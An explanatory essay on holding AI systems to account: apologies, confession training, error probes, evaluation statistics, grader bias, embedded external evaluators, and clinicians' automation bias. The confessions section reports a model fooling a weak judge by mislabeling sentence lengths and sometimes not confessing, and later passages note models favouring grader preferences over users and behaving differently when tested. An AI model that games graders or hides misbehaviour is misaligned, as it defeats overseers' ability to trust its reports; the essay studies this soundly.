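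The stronger argument from Magnus and colleagues is that chatbots lack the capacities an apology requires. Apologising is an act, like promising, and it involves taking an attitude towards one's own conduct. They doubt that chatbots could have such first-person attitudes, even if chatbots had beliefs about the world. An apology also repairs a relationship only if the person apologising can intend to act differently. Many chatbots keep no record of a conversation after it ends, and better performance later would not show that the apology had expressed a decision to change. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when the complaint has no basis. If a person did that, others would soon stop taking their apologies seriously.

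They argue that Mallory's idea of make-believe does not help with apologies. Pretending that a chatbot asserts things can be useful, because the user learns about the world, but pretending that it apologises only encourages fantasies about the chatbot. They allow for exceptions, since apologies would at least carry information if a system apologised more strongly for graver errors and not at all when it had been right. The studies of pushback suggest that many models do not apologise this selectively.

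Polite apologies from an AI system could do harm. Magnus and colleagues cite research in which users preferred apologies with explanatory detail and expressions of empathy, and a study that treats apologies as a way to keep customers' trust after a failure. A company could therefore improve the apologies instead of the answers.

Insightful self-criticism is no better evidence that a system has corrected a fault. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. DeepSeek V4 was right 23 per cent of the time, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, though its stated confidence averaged 88 per cent. After learning the correct answer, it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations of its choices. Each session started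 afresh, so it had no chance to learn from those explanations. Three texts are too few to show much about stereotyping in general, but the results illustrate how a system can describe a fault well and go on repeating it.

### Training models to report their own failings

OpenAI has tried to make self-criticism more informative. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, a *confession*, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating does not reduce that reward.

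In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled sentences of other lengths "(12)" and "(18)", which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. When the researchers trained the model with a weak judge like this, it learned to fool the judge in its answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

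*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could happen. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge. Training on the answer then rewards cheating. In the confession, the model can show how it cheated, which is easy to verify. As long as an honest confession convinces the judge more often than a false one would, honesty gets more reward. The argument is weaker when a failing is hard to verify, because the claim that nothing went wrong may be as hard for a judge to check as the answer itself.

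Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, not only of those in which the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all responses, it would have failed to confess in 22 per cent of those. Barak and colleagues found that, after a later round of training, the model admitted bad behaviour more clearly in most tests, but apparently less clearly in one where it had deliberately given wrong answers. Confessions were also often worse than the model's written reasoning at revealing the influence of a planted hint.

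Most of the failings that confessions missed involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not recognised. This limits how much confessions could help the hospital. They might usefully reveal that the assistant had found no relevant guideline and answered anyway. But if the guideline itself was wrong, the assistant would honestly report no error.

Models may nevertheless contain information about their errors that they don't report. For *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict from a small model's internal activity whether its reasoning would lead to a wrong answer. In 65 per cent of cases with wrong answers, the probe indicated an error while the model stated high confidence. Given one right and one wrong piece of reasoning, the probe distinguished them correctly about 79 per cent of the time,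 compared with 59 per cent for a program that used only the text. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also found more information about accuracy inside a model than in its stated confidence. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) draws the philosophical conclusion that a system's assessment of its own reasoning can miss an error to which other parts of the system are sensitive.

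None of the four methods in the first study improved the answers much by using the probe's signal. An operator might still use such a signal to decide which answers a pharmacist should check, because spotting a likely error is easier than fixing it.

### A correction procedure

A chatbot cannot withdraw a claim from everyone who relied on it, so the operator needs a procedure for doing so. It would start with a way to report errors to a person, which the email address in the Munich case did not provide. A thumbs-down button that feeds straight into retraining is also a poor substitute, because people's ratings reward agreement, which is one source of sycophancy. Somebody has to compare the disputed claim with the evidence, without counting the assistant's apology as evidence of an error, and tell the person who reported it what they decided.

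The fix depends on the cause. If a guideline is wrong, the hospital can remove it. If the model is answering from memory, the seller may have to block the answer, add a passage that contradicts it or change the model. Sometimes a developer has to withdraw an entire version. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) recounts that OpenAI did this in 2025, when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. A rollback changes future answers for everyone at once but doesn't correct any that users already have.

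The testers should ask the original question many times to check the fix. If the assistant still gives the old answer one time in twenty, ten trials will all give the corrected answer about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). It takes 59 trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The testers should also reword the question, use the drugs' brand names and push back against the corrected answer, since an assistant that changes its answers easily under pressure may return to the error. They should repeat the tests whenever the seller changes the model, and check that the fix has not introduced errors into answers about related drugs.

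The hospital then has to tell the people who relied on the claim. It can find them only if its log links answers to users. It should search for the claim rather than the exact sentence, because the assistant may have worded it differently for different users. A useful notice states what the assistant told the doctor and when, what the hospital now believes, and what to do for patients who have already taken the drugs. The doctors must pass the correction on to those patients, who never saw the assistant's answer. A company that runs a public search engine may not know who read a false summary, but it could show a correction to anyone who runs the same search over the following months, and state plainly that an earlier summary was wrong.

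## What evaluations and audits can show

A correction procedure deals only with errors that somebody reports. To find the rest, the hospital has to test the assistant or let an outsider examine it. Either way, somebody makes a new claim, such as "the assistant is accurate on drug interactions", and has to answer for that claim too.

### Behaviour, output and grounds

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. Behavioural evaluation tests whether users accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. The second kind tests whether the system and its outputs meet criteria such as accuracy, calibration or fairness. The third, which the paper calls epistemic-relational evaluation, assesses whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output.

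Assessments of an output, a user's decision to accept it, and her grounds for relying on it can give different results for the same answer. A doctor in a hurry accepts a correct answer because the screen carries the hospital's logo. She is right to accept it but has hardly any grounds for relying on it. Another doctor reads the cited passage, checks that it covers patients with kidney disease, and follows a guideline that later proves wrong. She has good grounds for relying on it, even though the output is false. Most published citation and threshold scores describe outputs, so they cannot show which doctor had good grounds.

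Karnatak and colleagues derive three conditions for adequate grounds from the idea that a trustworthy informant is competent and pays attention to what the audience needs. They ask only whether a model's outputs work as a good informant's statements would, without assuming that the model has beliefs.

*Epistemic humility* requires the system to show its limits while the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and to tell the user what to do about them. "The studies left out patients with kidney disease, so ask a pharmacist" would qualify if the system keeps the warning when the doctor replies, "So I can go ahead?" *Epistemic access* requires that users can find the evidence for a claim, understand why the system selected it, and contest the output. A link to a sixty-page guideline would probably not be enough on a busy ward. *Resistance to epistemic injustice* requires the system to give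 people's information the same weight whatever their name or way of speaking suggests about them, and to take users seriously even if they have no professional standing.

Whether a system meets these conditions depends partly on its users. Karnatak has also studied AVA-AI, a research assistant for policy professionals. When it could search only about 50 reports, it declined 40 to 70 per cent of questions, and users took the refusals as a sign that it couldn't do much. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, AVA-AI declined fewer than 10 per cent, and users could read a refusal as a judgement about the evidence.

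### Whether all three conditions are necessary

Karnatak and colleagues argue that each condition is a threshold, so a system that fails one cannot make up for it by doing well on another. To show this, they remove one condition at a time. One system might disclose its limits and sources but draw on sources that marginalise some communities. Another might disclose its limits and respect its users but give them nothing they can inspect. A third might let users inspect and contest everything but express more confidence than its evidence supports. Each system has a different fault, so they conclude that all three conditions are necessary.

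The argument shows that the faults are different, but not that each one deprives a user of adequate grounds. Since the framework is about particular users and outputs, a single counterexample is enough to refute the second claim. Suppose the assistant answers "Yes" where two small studies justify only "probably". The doctor opens the guideline, reads about the studies and orders a blood test as a precaution. The assistant showed no humility, but access to the guideline gave her adequate grounds for ordering the test. Karnatak and colleagues could reply that without a warning she had no reason to open the guideline. That is a good reason to require warnings, because most doctors on most days won't look, but it does not make a warning necessary in every case.

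Access has a similar exception. If the chief pharmacist has checked an answer and tells the doctor that it is right, the doctor can rely on her word without inspecting anything, and can refer any challenge to her. Karnatak and colleagues come close to conceding this, since they would accept audits, summaries of the evidence or other ways to contest an output where trade secrets prevent full disclosure.

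The third condition is the hardest to assess, because injustice does not always affect the grounds that a person relying on an output has for trusting it. IatroBench, a medical benchmark, presented 22 clinical cases to five models, both as a patient's question and as a doctor's. The models gave the doctors more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. The patient was badly served, but the psychiatrist may have had excellent grounds for following the advice.

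In other cases, injustice does weaken the grounds for relying on a system's output. Karnatak and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan changed only the names on résumés and had three models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of the comparisons by race. A recruiter who relies on such a ranking is relying partly on the names. Likewise, if the hospital's assistant gives less weight to a symptom when a nurse reports it than when a consultant does, the nurse may get a worse answer about the same patient.

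The conditions are therefore more useful as a list of separate ways to fail than as strict requirements. Karnatak and colleagues recommend reporting a result for each condition instead of one overall score, since a system with 95 points for humility, 95 for access and 20 for equal treatment would average 70, which hides the low score for equal treatment. This advice holds even if the conditions aren't strictly necessary.

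The list requires that users can contest an output, but it doesn't require a person to consider the objection, give reasons or bear the consequences. A system could therefore meet all three conditions without anyone being accountable for what it says.

### What a pass allows anyone to claim

Any evaluation fixes in advance the materials, the task, the scoring standards, the inferences that the result permits, and what counts as a failure. Jing calls these the "evaluation contract". Nobody could compare two systems without them, but a result holds only within them. For example, software that passes its tests does what the tests check for, but the programmers may still have misunderstood what users needed, and the program may still be unsafe to put into service.

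Jing's main counterexample is a long historical report. Every citation is genuine, every cited page exists, and the report passes checks of its facts, coverage and internal logic. But its central judgement about what caused the events just repeats another scholar's. The report does not work through the contrary evidence in the original documents or explain why that scholar's generalisation applies to the question at hand. If a journal or a platform then presents the report as an established historical interpretation, it is using a pass on narrow checks to support a much larger claim. Jing calls this "standing substitution", and applies the term only if nobody has added evidence for the larger claim and that claim is no longer restricted by the limits of the original evaluation.

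Borrowing a judgement is acceptable in itself. A report that credited the other scholar and presented itself as a summary would be respectable, and the hospital wants its assistant to repeat what the guidelines recommend. But the second fault in Jing's example has a close parallel on the ward. A citation checker would give full marks to an answer that accurately cites "safe for adults", even if the doctor's question mentioned failing kidneys and the guideline was written without considering such patients.

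Jing tests whether a claim goes beyond the evaluation behind it by adding the evaluation's original limits to the claim and checking whether it becomes narrower. For example, if a seller advertises "95 per cent accuracy", the full claim might be 95 per cent accuracy on 300 questions from the adult wards of one hospital, answered by a version of the model that the seller has since replaced. Jing does not think it is enough to mention these limits in a footnote if the headline and buyers' decisions stay the same.

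### Evaluating the hospital's assistant

The hospital's medicines committee would first write down what its evaluation covers: the model version, the standing instructions, that day's version of the guideline collection, and questions about drug interactions from adult wards. It would also define what counts as a failure and say how it will use the result, for example to decide whether doctors may rely on answers about common drug pairs without calling a pharmacist. If it made these decisions later, it could pick a standard that the assistant happened to meet.

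The evaluators then sample claims from real use. Suppose the log contains 12,000 answers about drug interactions from the past three months. They remove anything that identifies a patient, pick 300 answers at random, and pick one claim at random from each, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Doctors' real questions contain abbreviations, missing details and mistaken assumptions that pharmacy exam questions lack, though exam questions would be easier to obtain. Picking only answers that drew complaints would miss errors nobody noticed.

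Two pharmacists check each claim without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third settles any disagreements. They judge whether the claim is true, and whether the cited passage supports it, at the strength the assistant stated it and for the kind of patient the doctor described. Suppose they find the following:

| | Passage supports the claim | Passage does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 264 | 21 |
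| False | 3 | 12 |

Of the 300 claims, 285 (95 per cent) are true, but only 264 (88 per cent) are both true and supported. A test of accuracy alone would also pass the 21 true claims that have no visible support. The three false claims with support come from faulty guidelines, so a better model would probably repeat them.

Next, the evaluators challenge a copy of the assistant on each question in several separate conversations. In one they ask "Are you sure?", in another they report that a senior colleague disagrees, and in a third they add a relevant fact, such as the patient's kidney failure. They record whether the answer changed and whether it should have. They also check access by giving some ward doctors two minutes to find the passage behind an answer, and equal treatment by asking some of the questions once as a consultant and once as a nurse.

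Every failure has a named owner, who must find the cause, fix it or explain why they can't, and report back to the committee by a set date.

| Failure | Owner |
|---|---|
| The guideline is wrong or out of date | The chief pharmacist |
| The search missed the right passage | The hospital's head of clinical software |
| The answer goes beyond the passage, or changes after an empty objection | A manager at the seller, named in the contract |
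| Doctors cannot find the passage in time | The seller's head of design |

When the cause of a failure is unclear, the chief pharmacist could own the failure, without thereby accepting blame, until somebody else takes over ownership. Otherwise, the hospital and the seller might each wait for the other to act.

The evaluators repeat the tests whenever anyone changes the model, its instructions, the search or the guidelines, so the contract must require the seller to announce changes beforehand. They reuse a fixed set of questions, including all past failures, to compare versions. They also draw a fresh sample from the log, because doctors' questions change and the seller may have adjusted the assistant to suit the fixed set. Until they finish, the hospital has results only for the old version.

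### No failures in 300 cases

Suppose a later round finds no failures at all in 300 cases. This does not show that the assistant never fails. If it fails at a rate p, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance that n cases in a row all pass is

(1 − p)^n

If the assistant fails 1 per cent of the time, its chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. At higher failure rates, the chance is even smaller. After a clean run, the evaluators can therefore say only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the doctors ask 400 questions a day, a rate just below 1 per cent would still mean almost four failures a day.

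As a rule of thumb, when no case fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Evaluators would therefore need about 3,000 cases without a failure to support a rate below 0.1 per cent. In a test of 300 cases, one failure raises the upper limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation requires independent cases, and questions to the same assistant often aren't independent. Suppose the 300 questions draw on only 30 guidelines, ten questions to each, and the answers for each guideline all pass or all fail. The evaluators then have only 30 independent cases, enough to show that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. The limit is also much weaker for small groups. If 20 of the 300 questions were about rare drugs and the assistant got them all right, its failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 14 per cent. The hospital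 should therefore test extra questions from the groups where errors would do the most harm, and report those results separately.

### Graders that miss failures

Checking 3,000 answers would take pharmacists weeks, so evaluators often use a language model as the grader. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases of such graders. They favour the answer shown first (an effect of 5 to 15 percentage points), longer answers, and answers from their own model family. Remedies include presenting the answers in both orders, using several graders, and publishing how much their verdicts vary.

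These remedies work less well when graders share a mistaken idea of what a good answer is. In IatroBench, a standard AI grader found no harm in 73 per cent of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful because they withheld help the patient needed. Its agreement with the physician was barely better than chance. The grader apparently treated refusals as safe.

A grader like this would also undermine the calculation about 300 clean cases. If it detects only 27 per cent of failures, a run with no *reported* failures shows only that 0.27 × p is below about 1 per cent, where p is the true failure rate. That rate could be as high as about 3.7 per cent, even if the cases were independent.

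A majority vote would not help either. If three graders each caught 27 per cent of failures independently, a majority would catch only about 18 per cent. Counting every failure that at least one grader reported would raise the share to 61 per cent, but would also produce more false alarms. In practice, graders with the same misconception would mostly miss the same cases, so the gain would be smaller. A safer method is for pharmacists to check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, estimate how many failures it misses, and correct the overall result.

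### Training to the test

A developer may also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on the test itself. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises this problem for tests of *alignment*, roughly whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Companies report scores on such tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, so auditors have few standards to apply.

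In joint work with OpenAI, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that models trained using graders can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as training goes on (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Two remedies are to keep the questions secret and to replace them often, and the hospital can do both by drawing new questions from its log. If a new version scores 97 per cent on the fixed set but 88 per cent on a fresh sample of similar difficulty, the seller has probably tuned the assistant to the fixed set, and the lower score is the better guide to its performance.

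Evaluators can also examine how a model is trained. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders should be able to start before a model is final. Until recently, they usually had to wait. Serious problems can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

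### Access, independence and the right to publish

A system is auditable if someone other than the company that runs it can check claims about it. That person needs access to the system and its records, independence from the company, and the right to publish what they find. Without access, an auditor can only repeat the company's account. An auditor who depends on the company has a reason to be lenient, and one who can't publish may find a serious fault without anyone outside the company learning of it.

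A May 2026 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, shows what an auditor can add (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a "no".

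METR objected to the grounds for Anthropic's conclusion, although a check of whether the conclusion was right would have found nothing wrong. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. The hospital's pharmacists never had this kind of exchange with the assistant's seller.

Independence is harder to secure, since companies control access and often provide the money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, and that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Even unpaid evaluators need the company to invite them back. For the pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February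 to March 2026)*, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, which no outsider could have examined without their consent.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. Shortly before the first announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

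On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't release everything, because some information could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that information instead, and share their evidence and conclusions. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

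On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors give the most detailed terms for these assessments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and to selected tests and records. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

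Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

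| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | A few models and selected records | Selected models, training data and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Further limits on publishing | None announced | No results on models used only inside OpenAI | Employees' remarks need confirmation |
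| May explain how redactions affected the conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR wider access than OpenAI gives its assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and its choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

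Giving an evaluator wide access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

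Readers of the redacted assessment have to take METR's word for much of it. That is better than taking Anthropic's word about itself, because METR has its own reputation to lose and can respond to questions. But if someone challenges a conclusion, METR may be unable to give its best reasons. The right to explain what is missing is valuable because it at least lets readers know which conclusions they cannot check. Cotra wants the evidence to be public, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. This is a strong argument for publishing test methods and results, but a weaker one for publishing details that would help someone misuse a model.

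None of these evaluators is checking drug interactions, so the hospital would have to write similar rights into its contract with the seller. The hospital could let a pharmacist from another institution, paid by the health authority, read the log, rerun old questions and publish the results without patients' data. Other hospitals that use the same assistant could then learn about its faults before those faults harm their own patients.

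### An early proposal for judging falsehoods

In *Truthful AI* (October 2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed creating institutions to judge whether AI systems are truthful. Some would evaluate systems before release, and others would rule on their statements afterwards. These institutions would look for "negligent falsehoods" rather than lies, because it is hard to establish whether a machine intends to deceive. A negligent falsehood is a statement that was unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture such institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

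Five years later, only parts of the proposal exist. Developers and testing firms measure factual accuracy before and after release, but a poor score doesn't prevent the release of a general-purpose chatbot. Courts rule on particular falsehoods, as in the Munich case, but only after someone sues, usually the person or company harmed. The general legal duty of truth that Wachter and colleagues advocate is still a proposal. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI study dangers such as models that deceive or evade control, and do not rule on the truth of everyday answers.

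The standard of negligent falsehood would cover any answer in which the hospital's assistant contradicted the guideline it was given. It would probably not cover the three false claims that came from faulty guidelines, because the assistant had little chance of recognising the errors, so the hospital would still need the chief pharmacist to answer for them. It would also not apply to the 21 claims that were true but unsupported, since a body that judges falsehoods has no reason to examine them.

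## Human responsibility for the final judgement in medicine and law

Few institutions rule on whether AI outputs are true, so hospitals and courts rely on an older arrangement in which a qualified person makes the final judgement, signs it and answers for it, whatever software they used. A doctor signs the prescription, a lawyer signs the brief (a written legal argument) and a judge signs the order. Under this arrangement, the hospital assistant's answer about the two drugs is only advice.

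The rule that a person is responsible for the final judgement serves two different purposes. That person may catch the system's errors, and can answer to whoever the decision affects. A person's signature sometimes serves only one of these purposes, or neither.

### What a signature requires

A doctor who signs forty prescriptions a shift, each with an AI assistant's advice on the screen, is recorded as the qualified person who decided every one. Whether she actually made each decision depends on her situation.

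The clinician needs enough competence to notice when an answer looks wrong, and enough time to check it. If opening the guideline and reading the cited passage takes two minutes, checking forty answers takes 80 minutes, which few wards could spare. She also needs access to the grounds for an answer, which for Karnatak and colleagues includes being able to identify its assumptions and omissions.

A doctor must also be free to reject the assistant's advice. If a hospital asks doctors to justify every rejection but never an acceptance, they will learn to accept the advice.

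Lastly, she needs an independent view of the case to compare with the assistant's answer. The hospital could ask her to record a provisional choice before she sees the answer, but this may reduce the assistant's benefit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but barely helped if they saw them afterwards.

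The hospital can use its log to check whether these conditions hold. A high approval rate proves little, since the assistant may usually be right. But if doctors typically approve its answers within six seconds, most of them aren't reading the guideline, and their signatures are mostly formalities.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt. Researchers measure it by giving people advice that contains known errors.

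*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received sound recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

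Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The average understates the damage because it includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those by about 28 points. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they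 were without any. The review also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, which is another reason to give doctors the grounds for an answer.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. All experience groups rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20 per cent correctly and very experienced readers 46 per cent.

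Better warnings may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score generated by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. People evidently heed some warnings, at least those that distinguish one answer from another. But half the advice in this trial was wrong. On a ward where errors are rare, a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms, and doctors might stop noticing them.

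### Rejecting an error without correcting it

Spitzer and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output, errors included, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The format with reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group, while the other two made no clear difference.

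Radiologists who saw the list of five suggestions followed a wrong first suggestion 63 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel the answer must be in it. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is less certain, because the model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned this way. One analysis that adjusted for this difference still showed a benefit, but another, limited to cases where the model did equally well in every format, found no significant effect.

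GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those it advised. When it reasoned step by step, it diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly. The radiologists who saw this reasoning kept 91 to 94 per cent of its right diagnoses and rejected 70 per cent of its wrong ones. They were still less accurate than the model, so they must have abandoned right diagnoses more often than they corrected wrong ones. This means that at most about half of their replacements for the wrong diagnoses can have been right.

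*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an older randomised study that found a similar pattern. GPT-4 performed well by itself, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning.

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics in which a program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers conclude that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. This is reassuring, but doctors who ignored the chatbot would also have written similar notes, and the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

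### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how physician review loosens in three stages.

| Stage | What the physician does | Who can answer for a particular prescription |
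|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription in advance | The physician and the company |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | The company, joined by the physician after the review |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The company alone, except for prescriptions in the sample |

A doctor makes the final judgement only in the first stage. In the second, the patient may already be using the cream when the doctor disagrees, so the doctor can only correct a decision they did not make. In the third, no qualified person looks at most prescriptions.

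The company's legal position is the same throughout. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and makes Nolla fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system. Nolla had to submit its terms of service for review before the launch, and they may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The state relaxes certain rules but expressly does not endorse the technology, so it is accountable to the public for permitting the experiment but not to patients for individual prescriptions.

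These clauses are stricter than the terms of most chatbots, but liability for harm doesn't give a patient someone who can explain why the system chose one cream over another. To be answerable in that sense, Nolla needs a clinician who can look up the case and give reasons, even if no clinician saw it beforehand.

The early stages also provide limited evidence about safety. Even if the physician finds no errors in the first 500 cases, the error rate could still be about 0.6 per cent. That rate is probably tolerable for acne creams, but the hospital should want far more evidence before letting the assistant prescribe to patients on blood thinners.

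### A lawyer's duty to check

A lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the brief's claims. In June 2023, a Manhattan judge applied this duty, which is much older than language models, in *Mata v. Avianca* to two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Some courts have since made the duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state court rule that requires anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist and are cited accurately.

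Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly figure fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he does not think the total is large, all things considered.

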